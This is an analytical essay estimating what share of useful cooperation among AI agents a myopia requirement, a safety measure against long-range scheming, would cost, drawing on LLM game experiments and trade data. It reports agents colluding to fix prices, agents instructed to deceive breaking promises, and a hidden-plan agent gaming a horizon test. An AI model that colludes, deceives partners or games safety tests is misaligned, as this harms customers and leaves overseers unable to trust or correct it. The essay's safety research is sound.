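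GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, appears to have several motives for cooperating. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) tested whether the model would accept an option that ended its own participation but gave its counterpart 10,000 extra credits. An agent that accepts can't expect the favour back. The model accepted less than half the time in most conditions, but often when its counterpart had different weights and similar capabilities. The paper also reports that reputation and the possibility of later favours played a part in the model's cooperation.

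### When a long future isn't enough

Some agents fail to cooperate even though they will almost certainly meet again. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on four kinds of dilemma, played for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them the chance of another round was 99%. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

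A longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every record length. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. One defection led to retaliation, and a long record kept both visible. When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an invented one of the same length that was full of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more.

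The chance of another round was the same throughout, so impatience can't explain the decline. These results also show that a test that varies this chance can underestimate the value of patience. An agent stuck in a cycle of retaliation may defect however likely another round is, even though it would have a strong reason to cooperate if it could start again.

Anthropic observed another failure in August 2026. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them with low rewards. Defecting earns more than mutual cooperation only if the partner cooperates, so agents that think alike gain nothing by all defecting at once. Anthropic's agents were similar enough for the superrationality argument to apply, but they didn't act on it. Anthropic's account doesn't give the payoffs or the number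 of rounds, so it isn't clear whether cooperation could have been stable.

Communication worked better in a November 2026 experiment. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The researchers reversed 10% of the agents' choices at random, so a defection could be an accident. Agents that weren't told to be kind or deceptive returned to cooperation after 9% of joint defections when they couldn't send messages, and after 22% when they could. Talking helped agents that already meant to cooperate, but agents told to deceive used it to keep exploiting their partners, and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

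### Pricing agents without a private channel

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a simulated market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

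When Anthropic removed all direct communication channels, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The board let each seller see immediately if another had undercut it, and quick detection reduces the patience needed to sustain an agreement. If the cheapest seller took every customer, the patience threshold for price-fixing would be 0.67 with three sellers and about 0.88 with eight.

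Anthropic did not vary the length of the game, so the observation doesn't show that the agents colluded because of the future. That explanation is plausible, since the agents in Keppo and colleagues' study stopped colluding when their prompts set δ to 0. But sellers built on the same model might also keep prices high because each expects the others to reason as it does. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the same agents that each market would open only once.

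### Goodwill or incentives

These results support two views of whether cooperation will need patience as models improve. One is that patience will become less necessary because developers train models to be considerate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated when they had nothing to gain from it later. The other is that models that reason better will be better at recognizing when defecting benefits them, which makes patience more necessary. The one-shot defections of August 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's behavior in the last round and the reasoning models of Zhu and colleagues fit this second view.

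For agents instructed to maximise their own payoffs, the evidence favours the second view. Most of the goodwill appeared in older or less analytical models, and some of it looks more like a failure to account for the incentives than concern for the partner. For example, GPT-4o mini's stated reason for cooperating in games that would probably end at once was to build trust. That kind of cooperation is likely to become less common as models improve.

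Claude Opus 4.6 provides the best evidence for the first view, since it adjusted sharply to its partners' behavior and still cooperated in many last rounds. Even then, it cited fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasons. Affonso notes that it may not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end. The result also comes from only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

The two views are compatible, because reasoning doesn't determine what an agent cares about. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of at least 2/3 has no temptation to leave the kitchen dirty, and better reasoning would only help it see that. So developers could replace some patience with goodwill, but they would have to train for goodwill deliberately and test each new model, and the owner's instructions could still override it. None of these experiments tested the same recent model both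 with a selfish goal and with no goal while varying the chance of another round. Such a test would show how much goodwill survives instructions to be selfish.

### Horizons in prompts and horizons in training

All of these tests set the horizon in the prompt. A stated chance of another round changes what the agent believes about the game, and a stated discount factor is an instruction about how to weigh later payoffs. A myopia requirement of the kind that MONA tries to meet would instead change how developers train the agent. Defecting when a prompt sets δ to 0.1 shows that a model can follow an instruction to be impatient, but the model may still look far ahead under a different prompt.

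The nearest evidence about training comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in a public-goods game. With 80 past rounds in view, the model cooperated 15 to 79 percentage points more often than before training in all four games, three of which the examples didn't cover. Foresight from training can therefore carry over to new situations, although the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever the consequences, because 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers trained the model to look further ahead, whereas a myopia requirement would do the reverse.

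DeepMind's auction experiment did compare agents trained with longer and shorter horizons, but both kinds ended up competing.

A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a long horizon and the other with a short one, and then give both copies the continuation-chance test. They should behave differently when another round is likely.

| | Another round is 90% likely | There is no other round |
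|---|---|---|
| **Trained with a long horizon** | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Trained to give the future no weight** | Defects | Defects |

This would also show whether the short-horizon training had worked. If the supposedly myopic copy cooperated at 90% and defected at zero, it would still be looking ahead. If it cooperated in both cases, it would have another reason to, such as goodwill, and the shorter horizon would have reduced cooperation little in this game. However, an agent hiding a long-term plan would have a motive to defect in both cases if it recognised the test, so defecting in both cases is weaker evidence about an agent's horizon than defecting only at zero.

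## Estimating how much cooperation a myopia requirement would cost

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much useful cooperation a myopia requirement would prevent. Google DeepMind researchers expect short-sighted training to lower performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they point out that a naive version might produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule them out for many jobs that people want done. Lower performance isn't the same as lost cooperation, but we can make a rough estimate of the latter from three numbers for each kind of cooperation:

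loss = share of total value × part lost under the rule × part not recovered

Adding up the results gives the total loss. For example, suppose teamwork with delayed benefits makes up 25% of the value that agents create by cooperating. If the myopia requirement stops all of it and overseers restore 80% through approval, the loss is 25% × 1 × 0.2 = 5% of the value of cooperation.

The part lost depends on how far ahead the rule lets agents look, and the part not recovered depends on how well substitutes such as approval, goodwill and contracts work. The shares are the hardest to estimate, because surveys tend to count the companies that use AI agents rather than how often those agents could gain by cheating one another.

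### Who AI agents work with

Most large companies don't yet run teams of agents. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion. Its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported that 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9% in the first. By September, KPMG's *Executive Insights* put the share developing or implementing multi-agent systems at 25%, up from 6%. The two increases aren't comparable, because KPMG (2026) listed orchestrating agents and developing multi-agent systems as separate categories in its first-quarter survey.

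Much of this work seems to take place inside a single company. The uses KPMG lists include aligning goals across departments (64%), supporting joint decisions (49%) and automating work that spans several departments (48%). Anthropic, which sells AI agents, worked with a research firm to survey more than 500 technical leaders for *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025). Of those surveyed, 57% reported using agents for work with several stages, but only 16% for processes that cross several teams. None of these figures measures how often agents deal with agents that belong to someone else.

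Agents with the same owner can still have different goals, as the agents that flooded a job queue with requests did. But an owner can usually change what it rewards its agents for, whereas two companies that compete or trade with each other can't easily give their agents the same goal.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, AI interactions are shifting from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is because assistants that used to deal only with their users now increasingly deal with other people's agents too. The foundation also notes that AI agents mostly lack counterparts to the norms, laws and institutions that help people cooperate. If both points are right, a larger share of agents' cooperation will depend on patience, and there will be fewer substitutes for patience at first.

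### Why counting games doesn't work

Counting the possible games gives one estimate of the share that are dilemmas, though it may not match the share in practice. If two players each have two choices, there are four possible outcomes. Each player can rank these in 24 ways without ties, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these describe the same game with the choices listed in a different order, and removing the duplicates leaves 144 games. Only one of them, or about 0.7%, is a prisoner's dilemma.

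This would be the share of dilemmas if people's rankings were drawn at random, but real situations are more systematic. A buyer who pays before receiving the goods gives the seller a reason to cheat, so the common practice of paying in advance can create millions of dilemmas. People also remove dilemmas on purpose, for instance by using a middleman.

Counting types also treats each as equally valuable, so a multi-year supply agreement and a disagreement about who holds the door would each count as one game. The rankings don't show how large the temptation is or how many rounds the parties will play, and both affect whether cooperation needs patience.

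### Conflict in everyday life

Researchers can instead ask people about the situations they face. In *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020) sent 284 people in the Netherlands seven messages a day for a week. Each message asked them to describe their latest situation involving another person and to rate how much the two people's interests conflicted. Only 9.45% of 7,167 situations scored above the midpoint of the conflict scale. In a separate sample of couples reporting on their time together, the figure was 7.25%. *Vitamin S* (Van Lange and Columbus, 2021) reports a figure of 13% for situations with strangers in the first sample.

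The people in the first sample also rated some laboratory games before playing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the prisoner's dilemma an average conflict score of 3.23 and the stag hunt 2.25. The most common kind of everyday situation received ratings much like those of the stag hunt.

Columbus and colleagues warn that the ratings can't show which game people were really in, so they don't establish that dilemmas make up less than a tenth of social life. Someone who expects to meet the other person again may see little conflict in a situation that would be a prisoner's dilemma if it happened only once. After two years of a clean kitchen, Ana and Ben would probably report that their interests agreed, even though each could still gain by skipping a Sunday. Their cooperation would then look safe in the survey results, although a myopia requirement could end it.

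The cutoff is also too high to catch every dilemma. People looking at an actual prisoner's dilemma gave it an average rating of 3.23, barely above the midpoint of 3, so many of them probably rated it at or below the midpoint. But some situations rated above the midpoint would contain no temptation to cheat. For example, a couple choosing between a film and a concert have a conflict, but neither gains by going out alone.

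Dilemmas may also matter more or less than their frequency suggests. In a pilot study, Columbus and colleagues found no link between how much conflict a situation involved and how important people thought it was. This is mild evidence that dilemmas aren't much more important than other situations, at least in ordinary people's lives over a week. It is weaker evidence about business, where one contract can be worth more than thousands of conversations.

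### How much trade runs through long relationships

Customs records give very different estimates. Heise (2019), in *Firm-to-Firm Relationships and the Pass-Through of Shocks*, used US import records from 1992 to 2011, excluding trade between related companies, and found that about 53% of these imports in an average quarter came from pairs of firms that had traded with each other for at least a year. Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2023), in *Longevity and the Value of Trade Relationships*, found that more than 80% of US imports take place between firms that have traded before. Their earlier paper, *Learning and the Value of Relationships in International Trade*, found that almost half take place in relationships of three years or more.

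Firms can have good reasons to stay together even if neither could gain by cheating. They learn about each other and invest in equipment that suits the partner's needs. Heise found that in relationships lasting six years, firms traded 21% more in the third year, when trade peaked, than in the first. Building such a relationship takes patience because it is an investment, even when there is no cheating to guard against. So long relationships probably account for a larger share of trade than dilemmas do.

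A narrower measure covers only relationships that serve to guarantee quality. In *Trade Disruptions and the Organization of Supply Chains*, Heise, Pierce and colleagues (2025) consider a buyer who can't observe how carefully a supplier works. The buyer can buy from whoever is cheapest and inspect every shipment. Or it can skip the inspections, pay one supplier more than the goods cost to make, and stop buying if the quality drops.

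The second method relies on the supplier's patience. Suppose that careless work would save the supplier c per shipment, and that the buyer's premium gives it a profit of π per shipment. An honest supplier earns π / (1 − δ) over the whole relationship. One that cheats earns π + c once and then loses the customer. Staying honest is at least as good if

π ≥ c × (1 − δ) / δ.

If c is 10, a supplier with δ = 0.9 needs a premium of 1.1 per shipment. At δ = 0.5 it needs 10, and at δ = 0.1 it needs 90. At δ = 0, no premium is large enough, so the buyer has to inspect the goods or do without them. As in the trust game, only one side has to be patient.

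Buyers who rely on relationships can be expected to use few suppliers for many shipments. Heise, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *How do Firms in Different Sectors Organize their Supply Chains?*, use this pattern to estimate how common such buying is. They classify purchases as relational if the number of suppliers per shipment would have been in the bottom quarter in the late 1990s. By this measure, relational purchases made up 78% of the value of manufacturers' imports from unrelated firms in 2002–2007, compared with 69% for retailers and 51% for transport and warehousing companies.

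The researchers chose the cutoff of one quarter, and another choice could easily raise or lower these percentages. Using an economic model fitted to the data instead, the same team estimated that 9.5% of US imports from China were relational, compared with 52.1% from the rest of the world (Heise and colleagues, November 2025). The evidence therefore doesn't support a single figure for the share of commerce that depends on the threat of losing a customer, but it suggests the share is well above the 13% of situations with strangers that people rate as conflicts.

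### Two scenarios

Because the evidence allows a wide range of estimates, this section uses two contrasting cases. The first is a company whose agents mostly work together, and the second is a market where agents act for many different people and companies. All the numbers in the next table are assumptions.

| Kind of cooperation | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate teamwork and conventions | 60% | 25% |
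| Teamwork with delayed benefits | 25% | 20% |
| Spot trades | 10% | 25% |
| Dilemma bargains | 5% | 30% |

The 5% for dilemma bargains with one owner is a little below the share of couples' situations that involved conflict. The 30% for those with many owners is between the 13% for strangers and the roughly 50% of trade that may depend on relationships. None of these studies measures teamwork with delayed benefits, so the 25% and 20% are guesses based on how much useful work requires effort well before it produces results.

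If a rule limits each agent to its present action and nothing replaces the lost patience, all the delayed teamwork and dilemma bargains disappear, while the other two kinds of cooperation remain. The loss is 25 + 5 = 30% with one owner and 20 + 30 = 50% with many.

Suppose an overseer rewards agents immediately for later effects, and this recovers 80% of the delayed teamwork and half of the dilemma bargains. The rewards should work less well for bargains because the overseer also has to judge how someone else's agent will behave. The loss is then 25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5% with one owner and 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.5 = 19% with many.

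A rule based on fixed episodes would stop less of the delayed teamwork. If an episode has ten rounds and benefits take two rounds to arrive, about 20% of this teamwork is lost. Suppose also that 80% of dilemma bargains fail because the agents know which round is last, and the other 20% survive because the agents don't know. If delayed teamwork makes up 25% of all cooperation and dilemma bargains make up 5%, the total loss is 25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 9%. If the shares are 20% and 30%, the loss is 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.8 = 28%.

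Developers could also combine episodes with approval for effects that come after an episode ends. If approval recovers the same proportions as before, the losses fall to 3% and about 13%.

| Version of the rule | Loss with one owner | Loss with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Present action only | 30% | 50% |
| Present action, with approval | 7.5% | 19% |
| Fixed episodes | 9% | 28% |
| Fixed episodes, with approval | 3% | 13% |

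Longer episodes reduce the loss by a much larger proportion with a single owner than in a market. If the episode had 100 rounds and benefits still took two rounds to arrive, only 2% of delayed teamwork would be lost. Without approval, the total loss would fall from 9% to 4.5% with one owner. With many owners, it would fall only from 28% to about 24%, because a known last round can undermine a bargain however distant it is.

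### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one number at a time, starting from the version with present actions and approval, where the losses are 7.5% and 19%. When a share changes, the combined share of the two kinds of cooperation that lose nothing changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Number changed | Loss with one owner | Loss with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Approval recovers all or none of the delayed teamwork | 2.5% to 27.5% | 15% to 35% |
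| Approval recovers all or none of the dilemma bargains | 5% to 10% | 4% to 34% |
| The share of delayed teamwork is half or twice as large | 5% to 12.5% | 17% to 23% |
| The share of dilemma bargains is half or twice as large | 6.3% to 10% | 11.5% to 34% |
| The rule also stops 10% of immediate teamwork | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| The rule also stops 20% of spot trades | 9.5% | 24% |

When all the agents have one owner, the delayed teamwork matters most, although discussions of cooperation usually centre on the prisoner's dilemma. The owner could remove every dilemma by making its agents share their rewards, but this would only reduce the loss from 7.5% to 5%. Without shared rewards, overseers would have to recover more than 70% of the delayed teamwork to keep the loss below 10%.

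It is hard to know whether they could. DeepMind's results are encouraging, because approval didn't have to be very accurate. In the grid game with the camera, Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's forecasts. Better forecasts made the agent do the intended task more consistently, but even with large errors the researchers could find an optimisation horizon that gave good performance without any cheating. So it may help to let agents look a few steps ahead where the overseer's judgement is poor, though the horizon would still have to be too short for them to discover harmful plans.

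In Heath's replication, by contrast, the best agent with a learned overseer did the task properly only about 12% of the time. If real overseers recovered that share of delayed teamwork, the loss with one owner would be 24.5%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Heath's agents received so little training. But both experiments used a small grid where each push of a box has predictable effects, and an overseer of a large software project would have to foresee far more.

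When there are many owners, bargains in dilemmas matter most. Even if approval recovers 80% of the delayed teamwork, overseers and other substitutes must recover more than 80% of these bargains to keep the loss below 10%.

Goodwill alone probably wouldn't achieve that. Columbus and colleagues had people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner, and 56% cooperated. If partners choose independently, both cooperate in only about 31% of pairs. Most of the newer language models tested in one-shot dilemmas cooperated less than these people.

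Inspections and contracts can recover more, depending on what they cost. Suppose a shipment is worth 20 more to the buyer than it costs to make, but the buyer can no longer trust the supplier. If an inspection costs 4, 16 of the 20 remains, or 80%. If it costs 15, only 25% remains. The premium paid to a trusted supplier doesn't reduce the total gain this way, because the supplier receives what the buyer pays.

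There is one estimate of the total loss. A 2024 version of *Tariff Rate Uncertainty and the Structure of Supply Chains*, by Heise, Pierce and colleagues, calculates that eliminating relational purchasing would reduce welfare about a third as much as ending international trade. If roughly half of trade were relational and its benefits were spread evenly, switching to spot purchases and inspections would recover only about a third of what the relationships provided. The loss with many owners would then be 24% instead of 19%. This calculation is very rough, and the abstract of the 2025 revision no longer includes the welfare figure, but it is a reason to doubt that contracts and inspections could replace long relationships without much loss.

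### What the averages leave out

The formula treats each kind of cooperation as a large collection of similar cases, but a few bargains may hold most of the value. Suppose that, of the 30% in dilemma bargains, 20 points come from a single agreement between two large companies. If approval recovers half of the smaller bargains, as before, the total loss is 9% when the large agreement survives the rule and 29% when it doesn't. The estimate of 19% is the average of these two outcomes and isn't close to either. The companies would have a strong incentive to protect the agreement with a contract, so the lower figure may be more likely, though a contract might not help if each side's work is hard to inspect.

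The mix of interactions will also change over time. If a proportion w of the value comes from dealings between many owners and the rest from dealings under one owner, the loss with approval is (7.5 + 11.5w)%, or about 10% when w is a quarter and 13% when w is a half. The loss could therefore look small while companies mostly use agents internally, then grow as the agents start to buy, sell and negotiate with outsiders.

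The rule would also change the mix of cooperation. People with myopic agents would divide large trades into small ones, pay on delivery, and give their agents shared rewards. These adjustments would reduce the amount of cooperation lost to the rule. But some projects would never start because nobody could find a good substitute for patience, and a survey of existing cooperation wouldn't include them.

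Another assumption is that myopic agents are as good at immediate teamwork as other agents. In theory they should be, since nobody gains by leaving a good plan. But somebody may need to look ahead to find the plan or lead a change to a better one. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, impatient pairs had more trouble matching than patient ones. The partners in those pairs wanted different outcomes, so agents with a shared goal should do better. Still, immediate teamwork is such a large category that losing even 10% of it would raise the cost with one owner from 7.5% to 13.5%.

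Spot trades may also suffer more than the scenarios assume, because some purchases that look like spot trades involve later delivery or hidden defects.

### Subtracting the harmful bargains

All of these figures are gross losses. They count the useful cooperation that would disappear, but not the price-fixing and other collusion that would disappear with it. The net loss is

net loss = useful cooperation lost − harm prevented.

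Price-fixing mainly moves money from customers to sellers, and this transfer doesn't count as harm in itself. The harm is the amount by which outsiders' losses exceed the participants' gains, for instance because customers go without something they would have bought at a fair price. A government that cared more about customers than sellers would also count part of the transfer as harm.

Suppose harmful bargains among many owners do net harm equal to 10% of the value of useful cooperation. If a rule with approval ended all of them, the net loss would be 19 − 10 = 9%. If overseers approved half of the harmful bargains because their own companies profited from them, the net loss would be 19 − 5 = 14%. The rule would be worth having on these grounds alone if the net harm were above 19% and the rule stopped all of the harmful bargains.

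Restricting only agents that have colluded would preserve more of the useful cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists a shorter planning horizon among the possible penalties for agents caught colluding. If such agents accounted for a tenth of the value of cooperation in each category, the gross loss would fall from 19% to 1.9%.

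But this approach depends on catching them. Idowu and colleagues note that the line between collusion and useful coordination depends on context, which current detection methods handle poorly. A developer could also replace a restricted agent with a slightly altered copy. If penalties are too harsh or too easily triggered, agents may also avoid legitimate cooperation. A general myopia requirement removes the need to tell good bargains from bad ones, but it does so by putting both at risk.

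The harm prevented should also include any long-range scheming that the rule stops, which could outweigh everything else. Suppose a scheming AI system could destroy the equivalent of a hundred years of useful cooperation between agents. Reducing the yearly chance of that by 0.1 percentage points would save the equivalent of 10% of a year's cooperation each year, which is more than the 7.5% lost with one owner. Nobody knows whether a myopia requirement would reduce the risk by that much, especially as short-sighted training may not produce short-sighted agents. We need some estimate of this benefit, as well as of the lost cooperation, to judge whether the requirement is a good idea.

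### Is the cost likely to be small?

People who expect a myopia requirement to prevent little beneficial cooperation can point to how agents work today. Most of the reported uses involve teams inside one company, where the owner can give the agents a common goal and judge their work. People describe most of their interactions, even with strangers, as free of serious conflict. The delayed benefits that matter most are often easy for an overseer to recognise. For example, an experienced programmer can see that a program needs tests without waiting a year. On this view, the right estimate is close to the 3% to 9% in the more favourable rows for one owner.

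The best reply is that overseers will be least reliable where agents are most useful. Companies want agents to do work that people lack the time or skill to do. If an agent proposes an unusual design whose benefits will take a year to appear, its overseer may not see why the design is good. Employers could limit agents to work whose value is obvious in advance, but then the agents would lose much of their advantage. With one owner, the loss rises by 2.5 percentage points for every tenth of delayed teamwork that approval fails to recover, so it reaches 15% if the overseer misses half.

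The argument that a myopia requirement would lose a lot of value starts with commerce. If about half of international trade depends on relationships in which suppliers protect their reputation, agents that can't care about reputation would do poorly at some of the most valuable work available to them. Dealings between owners are also likely to grow, which would make the losses of 19% to 50% with many owners the relevant ones. The total loss would keep rising as people handed more of their business to agents.

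The owners of myopic agents can still be patient. A supplier that wants to keep a customer for ten years can tell its agent to ship only good products, check that it does so, and reward it the same day. The customer's threat to leave still works because it influences the supplier's managers, even if it doesn't affect the agent. The trade studies measure how much depends on somebody being patient, and that could still be a person under a myopia requirement.

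This reply seems stronger than the argument it answers, at least for bargains that develop over months and involve a few large decisions. Managers already supervise such relationships, and the agents would only carry out their decisions. The reply is weaker for bargains between agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day, such as sharing computing capacity or correcting each other's data. No manager could approve each of these actions, so the owners would need automated overseers or fixed rules. If those overseers were patient AI systems, the requirement would move the long-term planning to them instead of removing it.
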